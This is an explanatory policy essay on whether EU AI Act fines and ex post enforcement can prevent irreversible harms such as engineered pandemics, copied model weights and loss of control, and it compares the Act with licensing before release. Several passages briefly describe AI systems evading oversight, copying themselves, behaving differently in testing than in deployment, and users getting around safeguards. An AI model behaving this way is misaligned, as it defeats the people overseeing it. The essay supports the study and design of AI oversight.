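# Can after-the-fact enforcement and fines under the EU AI Act prevent irreversible AI catastrophe?

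## The AI Office's powers and the problem of harm that cannot be undone

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the European Union's AI Act as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Much of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications. One chapter deals with the large models that power chatbots and software agents, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce it against the companies that make them. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, request its withdrawal, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) put that 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

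When a company sells a faulty product, it can usually repair the fault and compensate the customers, and a fine gives it a reason to do better next time. But if someone uses a model to design a pathogen that kills a million people, no payment can undo the harm. A fine could only have helped earlier, if the prospect of paying it led the company to test the model more carefully or hold it back. Some people think this deterrent, together with the Commission's other powers, is enough. Others think the most dangerous models should need an authority's approval before release, as nuclear plants and medicines do.

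### Punishing a harm and punishing a breach

*Ex post* enforcement is legal action after a breach or a harm, such as a fine, a recall or an award of damages. *Ex ante* regulation sets rules that a company must meet before it starts an activity or sells a product, whether or not it also needs an authority's approval. The strictest form of ex ante regulation is licensing, or prior approval, which forbids the activity until an authority approves it.

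"After the event" is ambiguous, though, because the event may be a disaster or a broken rule that has hurt nobody yet. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguished three stages at which the law can intervene. It can intervene before a dangerous act, as when the state refuses permission to operate a nuclear plant. It can intervene after the act, whether or not harm follows, as when a hotel pays a fine for opening without the required sprinklers even if no fire ever breaks out. Or it can intervene only after harm occurs, as when a court awards damages to victims under tort law.

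Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider (the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name) before its model has injured anyone. Article 101 allows a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the relevant rules of the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested, or refused access to a model that the Commission wanted to test. None of these grounds requires harm. A provider that releases a powerful model without the required safety work is in breach on the day of release.

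The Act provides no ground for fining a provider that fulfils every duty in it, even if the provider's model contributes to a catastrophe. The catastrophe might, however, be evidence that the provider's precautions were negligent. Victims would have to turn to liability law, which these provisions do not cover.

So the Act already imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs (ex ante regulation) and backs them with ex post enforcement, but it does not require a licence for these models.

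Punishing a breach can deter people who own too little to be deterred by punishment for harm, as Shavell showed with an example. In his example, an act brings a person a gain of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the gain, so society is better off without the act. If the law punishes only actual harm, the person has a 10% chance of losing what he owns, so he must own at least 500 for his expected loss to match his gain. If the law instead always imposes a penalty of 100 for the act itself, he needs to own only 50 to be deterred.

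More generally, a harm-based sanction deters only someone whose assets are at least the gain from the risky conduct divided by the probability of harm. That is ten times the gain if the probability is 10%, and a thousand times if it is one in a thousand. AI catastrophes, if they happen, will probably be rare and enormous, and the threat of punishment is weakest for harms of that kind. Economists call a party "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether an AI disaster could put frontier AI companies in that position. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which proposes liability and transparency rules for the same companies, acknowledges as a limit of its proposals that tort law comes too late to prevent every harm and needs regulation alongside it.

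Breach-based fines avoid much of this problem, but only if the authority reliably detects breaches. Shavell's example assumes that the penalty of 100 is certain. If the authority detects just one breach in ten, the person again needs assets of ten times the gain for the fine to deter them, and breach-based fines lose their advantage.

### Harm that no one can reverse

Irreversible harm is harm that no later payment, repair or withdrawal can undo. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) similarly calls a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when whatever can be done falls short. By that standard every death is irreversible, and ordinary safety law regularly deals with deaths. The AI cases differ because they combine permanence with scale, and three of them come up repeatedly.

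A model could give someone without specialist training the help they need to make a dangerous pathogen, which then spreads. Withdrawing the model the next day might stop a second attacker, but it would not stop the epidemic.

Another case is the copying of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the working model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A company may publish the weights deliberately, in an open-weight release, or a thief may take them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, weighs the privacy and cost advantages of running a model locally against the loss of monitoring and of the ability to recall it. The copying itself need not injure anybody, but it permanently removes the remedy of recall, because a recall order binds the company and other people hold the copies.

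The third case is lasting loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such systems would need abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and a tendency to use them harmfully. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The evidence for the three cases is uneven, because companies already publish model weights routinely, while the engineered pandemic and the loss of control remain forecasts.

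Economists of law have mostly not treated the permanence of a harm as a separate consideration. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that should decide between liability after an accident and safety rules before it: how much the authority knows compared with the companies, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. In this kind of analysis, a permanent harm counts the same as any other harm of equal size. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) gives irreversibility its own weight. It argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should accept some loss now, such as a delay, to preserve the "option" of preventing it later, keeping things as they are while better information comes in.

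These two ways of thinking lead to opposite advice for a regulator who knows little, as most regulators do when they face a new AI model. On Shavell's reasoning, the less the state knows compared with the company, the later it should step in, because harm is itself evidence of how dangerous the act was. In his example, someone leaves a live wire exposed, and a state that cannot tell how likely anyone is to step on it does better to punish the injury than the exposure. This is sensible for wires, because each accident does limited harm and the authority learns from it. The advice looks much worse when the first accident the authority could learn from may be irreversible. But Sunstein's approach also means going without whatever good a delayed model would have done. His argument supports giving up some benefits for the sake of caution, but it does not settle how much to give up.

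### Which models and which risks the Act covers

The Act calls the large models "general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3, such a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets this broadly, to include downloads and access through a cloud service or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. Even internal use can count if it is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. Article 2, printed as amended in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers based outside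 the EU.

The strictest duties fall on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act defines as large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, those that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes.

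Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, failures of control over models that do not follow human intent, and models that copy themselves. It also mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The recital directly covers pathogens and loss of control. It covers copied model weights less directly, by treating release strategy and the possible removal of guardrails as factors that make other risks worse.

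But the same list includes disinformation and discriminatory content, which can do serious damage but which people can often correct. Harm does not have to be permanent to count as a systemic risk, and the Commission has the same powers either way, so in that respect the class is wider than irreversible harm. It may also be too narrow. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ambiguities in the Act and a narrow reading in the Commission's guidelines leave a gap in the rules for ESM3, a model for biological design. The paper concludes that classifying ESM3 as a systemic-risk model does not seem possible under the current rules, even though such a model could make bioweapons easier to develop.

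Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Recital 114 calls for the necessary model evaluations, particularly before the model is first placed on the market. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will. A provider can break either rule long before anyone is harmed.

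### The AI Office and its powers

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. Legally, the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission. A single central body was chosen to pool expertise at EU level, according to Recital 162. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, according to the Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

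The powers form a rough ladder, although the Act does not always make one rung a condition of the next:

- **Information:** under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.
- **Evaluation:** under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself or through independent experts, with access that may extend to the source code.
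- **Measures:** under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds urgent interim measures that can keep a model off the market.
- **Fines:** under Article 101, the Commission can impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

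The scientific panel can send the Commission a warning, which Article 90 calls a qualified alert. The Commission may then use its powers to look into the matter, but it does not have to. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as a first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

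The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, so for the first year it could discuss them with providers but not compel compliance. Under Article 111, in the amended text on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* page, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, but newer models get no extra time. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. It did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement against model providers, according to a briefing by WSGR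 Data Advisor (2026).

### Three views

Whether these powers are suited to preventing irreversible harm depends on whether the threat of a fine changes what a company does, whether the AI Office would learn of a danger in time and could then stop the model, and whether any authority understands such models well enough to approve one. People disagree on these points.

Supporters of licensing want approval to be required in advance. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) argues that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches an approval scheme for frontier AI, arguing that its harms are too unpredictable for liability to control.

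Others favor enforcing the existing Act in full, because its duties already apply before any harm occurs. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights are among the bodies that have called for strong and effective enforcement of AI rules.

Opponents of licensing doubt that an authority could judge these models reliably and fear that trying would do harm. Even *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how to regulate such models, partly supports this worry, warning that a regime could backfire if it leads companies to move to countries with lighter rules.

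## The case for approval before release

Under the AI Act, a provider that has met its duties can release a model without permission. A licensing law would prohibit release without approval, so an authority with doubts would only have to withhold approval to block a model.

Requiring approval before release would also shift the burden of proof to developers. Today the Commission has to notice a problem and gather evidence before it can order a provider to act. The legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) proposed in *From Transparency to Justification* that the law instead presume high-risk AI models unlawful until their developers justify them. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), they turned this presumption into a licensing scheme. Before selling a high-risk system, a company would have to show that the system meets requirements for security, non-discrimination,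 accuracy, appropriateness and correctability.

Proposals to require approval before release are older than today's large models. Malgieri and Pasquale cite Andrew Tutt's 2017 article "An FDA for Algorithms", named after the US agency that approves medicines, and a 2019 opinion in which Germany's Data Ethics Commission called for official licensing of high-risk algorithmic systems. They argue that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and that lawsuits take years, so major damage can occur before a court has settled what the law requires. They also argue that some wrongs are too serious to compensate afterwards.

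Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that an authority that acts late can harm people whether or not it intervenes. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Some users had come to depend on these products and suffered real distress when they lost them. Malgieri and Pasquale still think the orders were right. The Commission would face the same problem if it wanted to recall a model that hospitals and businesses had built into their daily work. Deciding before launch avoids this problem because no users depend on the product yet.

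Malgieri and Pasquale wrote about uses that the draft AI Act called high-risk, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Their point that some wrongs are beyond compensation applies more strongly to engineered pathogens than to most of their own examples, because a court can at least partly repair the harm when a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone. They would first require licences from the largest companies, perhaps for systems that affect more than a million people, and use the fees to help fund the regulator. They would keep fines and lawsuits alongside the licence.

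### Licensing the most capable models

*Frontier AI Regulation* applied the idea to the most capable general-purpose models. Its 24 authors included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper described three features of these models that cause problems for a regulator who steps in late.

Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release. Users discovered, for example, that they could make a language model much better at some problems by asking it to reason step by step. A company may therefore release a dangerous model in good faith. Safeguards also fail, because users keep finding prompts that get around them. Copies of a model can also spread beyond the company's control. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted them on several websites within a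 week, against the terms of access. After that, Meta could not have withdrawn the model even if a regulator had ordered it to.

*Frontier AI Regulation* described licensing as a "more anticipatory, preventative approach" than penalties, which come after the fact. It considered two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would permit wide release, and to get and keep it, the developer would have to show that the model met specified safety standards. A development licence would apply earlier and could require, for instance, protection against theft and a risk assessment before a new training run.

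The earlier licence is meant to address the damage a model can do before its release date, when a thief can steal it and the company may already be using it internally. The United States has precedents for this kind of control. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections. The AI Act's duty to notify the Commission can also apply before release, but the provider does not have to wait for the Commission's approval.

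The proposal reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other forms of regulation look inadequate. In 2023 the authors did not think existing models had reached that level, and they warned that licensing them could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. They also wanted better safety standards and more expert regulators before governments began strict enforcement.

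Many campaigners now think the risk is high enough to justify requiring approval before release. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to US Senate leaders whose signatories included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. It said that the most advanced systems clearly present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). The signatories cited whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents involving AI agents. Such incidents are evidence that companies can lose control of their systems, but weaker evidence about how often a released model would cause a catastrophe.

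### Why waiting can be worth more than acting

The best theoretical support for licensing comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a piece of wild land and developing it. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but cannot restore the wilderness after developing it. If the owner expects to learn more about the land's value, preserving it has extra value because the owner can still act on the new information. This is true even if the owner is not averse to risk.

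Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that planners choose the irreversible option too often when they replace uncertain outcomes with their averages and ignore what they will learn later. Sunstein's argument for buying an "option" to prevent harm later rests on similar reasoning.

Like developing the land, releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, while a company that waits can still release them later. The following example shows how much this can matter, using illustrative numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

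Suppose a company has finished training a model. If the model is safe, releasing it brings society a gain of 10. There is a 0.5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it brings no gain and a loss of 1,000. A test can reveal the danger, but it delays the release, which causes a loss of 1. The test never raises a false alarm.

Releasing at once is worth, on average,

0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95.

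This is more than zero, so if there were no test to wait for, it would be better to release the model than to ban it. But suppose the test catches every dangerous model. Then waiting for it is worth

0.995 × 10 − 1 = 8.95.

The model is equally likely to be dangerous in both cases. Waiting is worth 4 more because the authority learns whether the model is dangerous while it can still refuse approval.

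Real tests are imperfect. If the test catches a share *q* of dangerous models, waiting is worth 3.95 + 5*q*. This equals 4.95 when *q* is 0.2, so the test must catch a fifth of the dangerous models to break even. This somewhat strengthens the case for licensing, because a mediocre test is enough when the possible loss is very large.

Now suppose the company could recall the model quickly enough to cap the loss at 20. Releasing at once would then be worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 20 = 9.85, more than the 8.95 from waiting for a perfect test. The expected loss from the danger is now only 0.1, so spending 1 to detect it isn't worthwhile.

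| Choice | If the loss of 1,000 is permanent | If a recall caps the loss at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 4.95 | 9.85 |
| Wait for a test that catches a fifth of dangerous models | 4.95 | 8.87 |
| Wait for a test that catches half | 6.45 | 8.90 |
| Wait for a test that catches all | 8.95 | 8.95 |

The argument depends on irreversibility. When a product can be reliably recalled, as most ordinary products can, releasing it first and correcting mistakes later is the better policy. A recall might instead work in some cases and fail completely in others. In the example, it would have to work about 82% of the time for releasing first to be as good as waiting for the perfect test.

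A company can at least stop further misuse of a model on its own servers by withdrawing it, but it can't recall published weights. The case for approval before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models.

### What the test has to deliver

The example favors the test by assuming that the authority never blocks a safe model. Suppose instead that the test catches every dangerous model but also leads the authority to refuse some safe ones permanently. Each of these refusals forgoes a gain of 10, but waiting remains worthwhile until the authority refuses about 40% of the safe models, which leaves a lot of room for error. A test that catches only a fifth of the dangerous models leaves no such room, because it only breaks even when it raises no false alarms.

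Delaying a model's release is also useful only if the authority learns something in the meantime, and some information may come only from use. *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company must deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. If that were true of the dangerous abilities, an authority could hold a model back for a year and learn little. The paper also notes that models may behave differently in testing and in deployment, so a model could pass the test and still be dangerous.

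A staged release is a partial answer. The company could first give access to a limited group of users, on its own servers, and learn from what they do while it can still withdraw the model. The deployment licence in *Frontier AI Regulation* would allow this, because it covers wide release. But some harms would still be irreversible, since a single user might start an epidemic. A small group may also never discover an ability that a million users would find.

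An authority can also wait too long. Once tests stop revealing anything new, further delay only adds costs. In the example, permanently refusing an untested model would be worth zero, compared with 4.95 for releasing it at once. The economics of irreversible choice therefore supports delaying a model's release while someone learns more about it, but not a licensing authority that never decides.

### When delay costs lives

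The main objection to requiring approval before release is that delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a new model would speed up the search for medicines and an authority holds it back for six months, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived.

Deaths caused by delay are as permanent as deaths caused by a release, so a fair comparison has to count both. This holds even though the authority can end a delay at any time and nobody can undo the release of weights. In the example, the harm of 1 includes the lives lost through delay.

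In general, testing is worthwhile if the chance that a model is dangerous, times the share of dangerous models the test catches, times the harm a dangerous model would do, is greater than the benefit lost to delay. With the numbers above, that product is 5 for a perfect test. If delay loses more than 5, which is half the benefit of a safe model, it is better to release at once. If each month of delay loses 1, a perfect test justifies a wait of up to five months, and a test that catches half of the dangerous models justifies up to two and a half.

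The same calculation works for lives. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a model would lead to a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected death toll is 5,000, so waiting for a perfect test is worthwhile if the delay causes fewer than 5,000 deaths. If the test catches only a fifth of dangerous models, that limit falls to 1,000. But if the chance of the pandemic is one in a million, the expected toll is one death, and almost any delay to a model that saves lives would cause more deaths than it prevents.

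Requiring approval before release does more harm than good when the danger is very unlikely, when the test is poor, or when the delay is long and the model unusually useful. People disagree most about how likely the danger is. Those who think human extinction is a real possibility also put the loss far above a million lives, so for them even a tiny chance can justify a long wait. No experiment can settle this disagreement as a clinical trial can settle whether a drug works, because nobody can repeat the release many times and count how often catastrophe follows.

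Delaying a new model's release deprives people only of its advantages over the models already available. If researchers can do nearly the same work with last year's model, they lose little by waiting a few months. The same reasoning can also count against licensing, because holding a model back prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available elsewhere.

Approval decisions are hardest for models that would protect people from catastrophe. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that AI systems that find software flaws could help defenders more than attackers, if defenders can find and fix the flaws first. Delaying such a model might leave hospitals and power grids exposed for longer, which could do as much harm as the authority wants to prevent. An authority could reduce this harm by approving early access for defenders while it tests the model for wider release.

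### What lawmakers and advisers have proposed

Several US senators and representatives now want the government to be able to block the release of advanced models, but their proposals differ on what happens if the government does nothing. In that case, a company could release its model under a veto system but not under a licensing system.

In September 2026, the draft closest to approval before release was a US Senate proposal for a government veto. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were debating a law that would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe,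 and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would move some of the burden of proof to the companies, as licensing does. But if the secretary did not ask, or the government had not finished its tests by the release date, a veto alone would not delay the release. In the example, a veto is as effective as a licence only if the government always knows the test result before release.

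Other bills focus on testing or penalties. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote to congressional leaders. Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). This resembles the AI Act in its basic design, since companies would have to follow rules from the start and pay if they broke them.

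A House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill relies on stopping a model later, which is sensible if a shutdown would limit the damage but a poor approach if other people already hold the weights.

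The organizations that signed the letter published by ARI asked for something close to a licence without using the word. They want binding government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them, including for internal use. Unlike a licensing authority, the evaluator would report its findings but not decide whether a company may deploy the model.

The European advisers who have put most weight on irreversibility are the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. On 16 November 2026 they issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. Its abstract says lower-risk applications may move faster. For uses that are dangerous, largely autonomous or "difficult-to-reverse", it calls for more testing, closer human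 supervision and working safeguards, but does not ask for a licence. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) lists the statement's four recommendations: keep the rules strong, go more slowly where the danger is greater, develop the ability to evaluate models independently, and set up a safety system that keeps learning from experience.

This advice shares the main premise of the case for licensing, that releases which are hard to undo need more care beforehand. A licence would be one way to ensure the stronger testing happens before release. The two groups instead rely on effective enforcement of the AI Act and other EU law, and on giving Europe the expertise to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them.

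## The case that the AI Act already acts before harm

AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU considers the AI Act strong enough to protect people from dangerous AI because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks, under threat of huge fines or even bans. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's technology policy, has praised the Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents. Many campaigners think the Commission is too cautious, but they mainly want it to use the powers it already has.

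On this view, the AI Act is ex post only in how the Commission punishes a breach. The duties for the largest AI models start before training has finished.

### Duties that begin during training

The first duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks. The European Commission's *Article 52* page shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this deadline. In practice, the trigger is a threshold of 10^25 operations. Companies reserve computing power well before a large training run, so they can usually tell beforehand whether they will cross it. In its guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the run starts and to notify within two weeks if the estimate reaches the threshold. A provider whose estimate falls short must keep counting, in case the model crosses the threshold later.

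The Commission learns little about danger from a notification, which mainly has to state the estimated amount of computation and how the provider calculated it. The provider can add arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. Malgieri and Pasquale want the same reversed burden of proof for licensing, but here it affects only which duties apply, not whether the provider may release the model.

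The European Union's *Article 55* requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and providers must consider risks from the model's development as well as from its release and use. Only the reporting duty applies after something has gone wrong, and even then the harm may not have happened yet, because the AI Office counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident.

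Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which gives the model its general abilities. The provider must therefore assess risks and guard against theft while it still holds the only copy. These duties cover part of what a development licence would do, but the provider does not need permission to start the run.

A provider could challenge this interpretation by arguing that the Act does not cover a model still in training, since its definition leaves out research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could reply that Article 55 explicitly mentions risks from development, and that Article 52 provides for notification before a model is finished. But the guidelines are not legally binding, though they will guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose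 AI models* page. The doubt matters most for a company that keeps its strongest model for internal use and may never put it on the market.

### What the Code of Practice requires before release

Article 55 does not define how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a more detailed way to comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act. The Commission expects them to explain how their own measures do so, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and warns that they may face more requests for information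 and model access.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* first requires each company to write a framework, a document that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. For most of these risks, the company must define tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, one tier might be the ability to help a trained biologist with known methods, and the next the ability to guide a beginner through the whole process. The company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

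Before releasing a model, the company must carry out a full risk assessment. It must identify the systemic risks, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin, because tests can miss some of what a model can do and users can get around safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

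So a signatory has promised not to release a model with unacceptable risks. A licensing authority would apply much the same rule, but under the Code the company applies it to itself. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter's minimum standard goes "far beyond current industry practices" and could improve safety if enough companies adopt it.

The company then sets out its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It must include the results of the relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. It must also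 provide any available reports from outside evaluators, or justify not having used any.

The Code has limited legal force. Following it helps a provider demonstrate compliance, but does not create the legal presumption of compliance that official European standards would. The July 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity across the EU. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers thought such approval unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect. To fine a signatory that broke a promise in the Code, the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act itself.

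### When the report is due

A signatory must write the Model Report before placing the model on the market, and must give the AI Office access to the report "by the time" it does so. The AI Office may therefore receive the report on the day of release.

The AI Office may receive the full report even later. If it considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, provided the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the decision to proceed and describe any important changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the detailed test results, the description of the safeguards and the outside evaluators' reports.

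A company can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to reply to its report. The Code's measures on reporting and release set no review period and do not require the AI Office to approve the report.

The timetable below shows how this could work for a signatory that uses all the time allowed. The dates are invented, but the intervals come from the Act and the Code.

| Date | What happens |
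|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company learns that its model will cross the threshold |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 12 April | Last day to confirm the framework |
| 19 April | Last day to give the AI Office the framework |
| 1 September | The company releases the model, and the Model Report is due |
| 22 September | Last day for the full report, if the company qualifies for the extra time |

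In this example, the AI Office knows about the model for five and a half months before release but may not see the full safety evidence until three weeks after release. If the company publishes the weights on 1 September, the evidence will arrive too late for the Office to prevent copying.

The Code lets a company decide, based on its own assessment, whether to publish a model's weights. It lists withholding them at first as one example of a safeguard.

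### Dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office can learn more before release by talking to the provider. Its guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" while providers train their models. According to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with providers throughout the first year and planned to continue or even intensify them after August 2026.

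Starting with dialogue is reasonable because if the AI Office's specialists find a gap in the tests during training, the company can fix it cheaply. A formal order after launch would cost more, and the company might fight it in court. But under the guidelines, the talks are also meant to ensure "timely market placement", and an office that is helping a company launch on schedule may find it harder to ask for a delay. The Commission must also keep the companies' confidential information secret, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether a conversation changed anything.

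Article 93 provides a more formal option, under which the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

Commitments could fill a gap in the Commission's powers. Under the same article, the Commission can request specific measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but the article does not mention Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. A provider can offer a commitment without waiting for an evaluation. For example, it might promise to keep a model's weights private until independent experts have finished testing it. Once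 binding, such a promise would work much like a condition on a licence.

However, the provider has to make the offer. Christoph compares the procedure with EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behavior. He warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

The 2026 amendments created a more detailed commitments procedure for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. The AI Office can fine a company for breaking its commitments, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks them, if the company gave misleading information, or if the facts change. Article 93 contains no such list for models. A commitment about a model therefore needs to state precisely from the start what the provider must do, by when, and how the AI Office will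 check.

### The pre-market checks that the EU did adopt

The amendments also made the Commission responsible for checking some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, as it had proposed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 75(1e) to the Act, which makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for testing these systems and verifying that they meet the Act's requirements. Notified bodies, which are independent organizations designated to assess products, do the testing on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays.

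These checks apply to high-risk AI systems that need an outside assessment and that the AI Office supervises, not to general-purpose models themselves. With some exceptions, the Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The Act also lists sensitive uses separately from regulated products. Of these, only biometric uses, such as face recognition, currently come under the rules on outside assessment. The high-risk rules for the listed uses will not apply until 2 December 2027.

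The AI Act can require a company to get an outside check from a notified body before selling a face-recognition system, but not before releasing the general-purpose model underneath it. EU lawmakers therefore accept pre-market checks in principle. But a notified body can test a face-recognition system against requirements for a known use, while a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses that its developer never planned. The existing checks are a precedent for requiring licences for general-purpose models, but they do not show that such licensing would work.

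### The call to use every power

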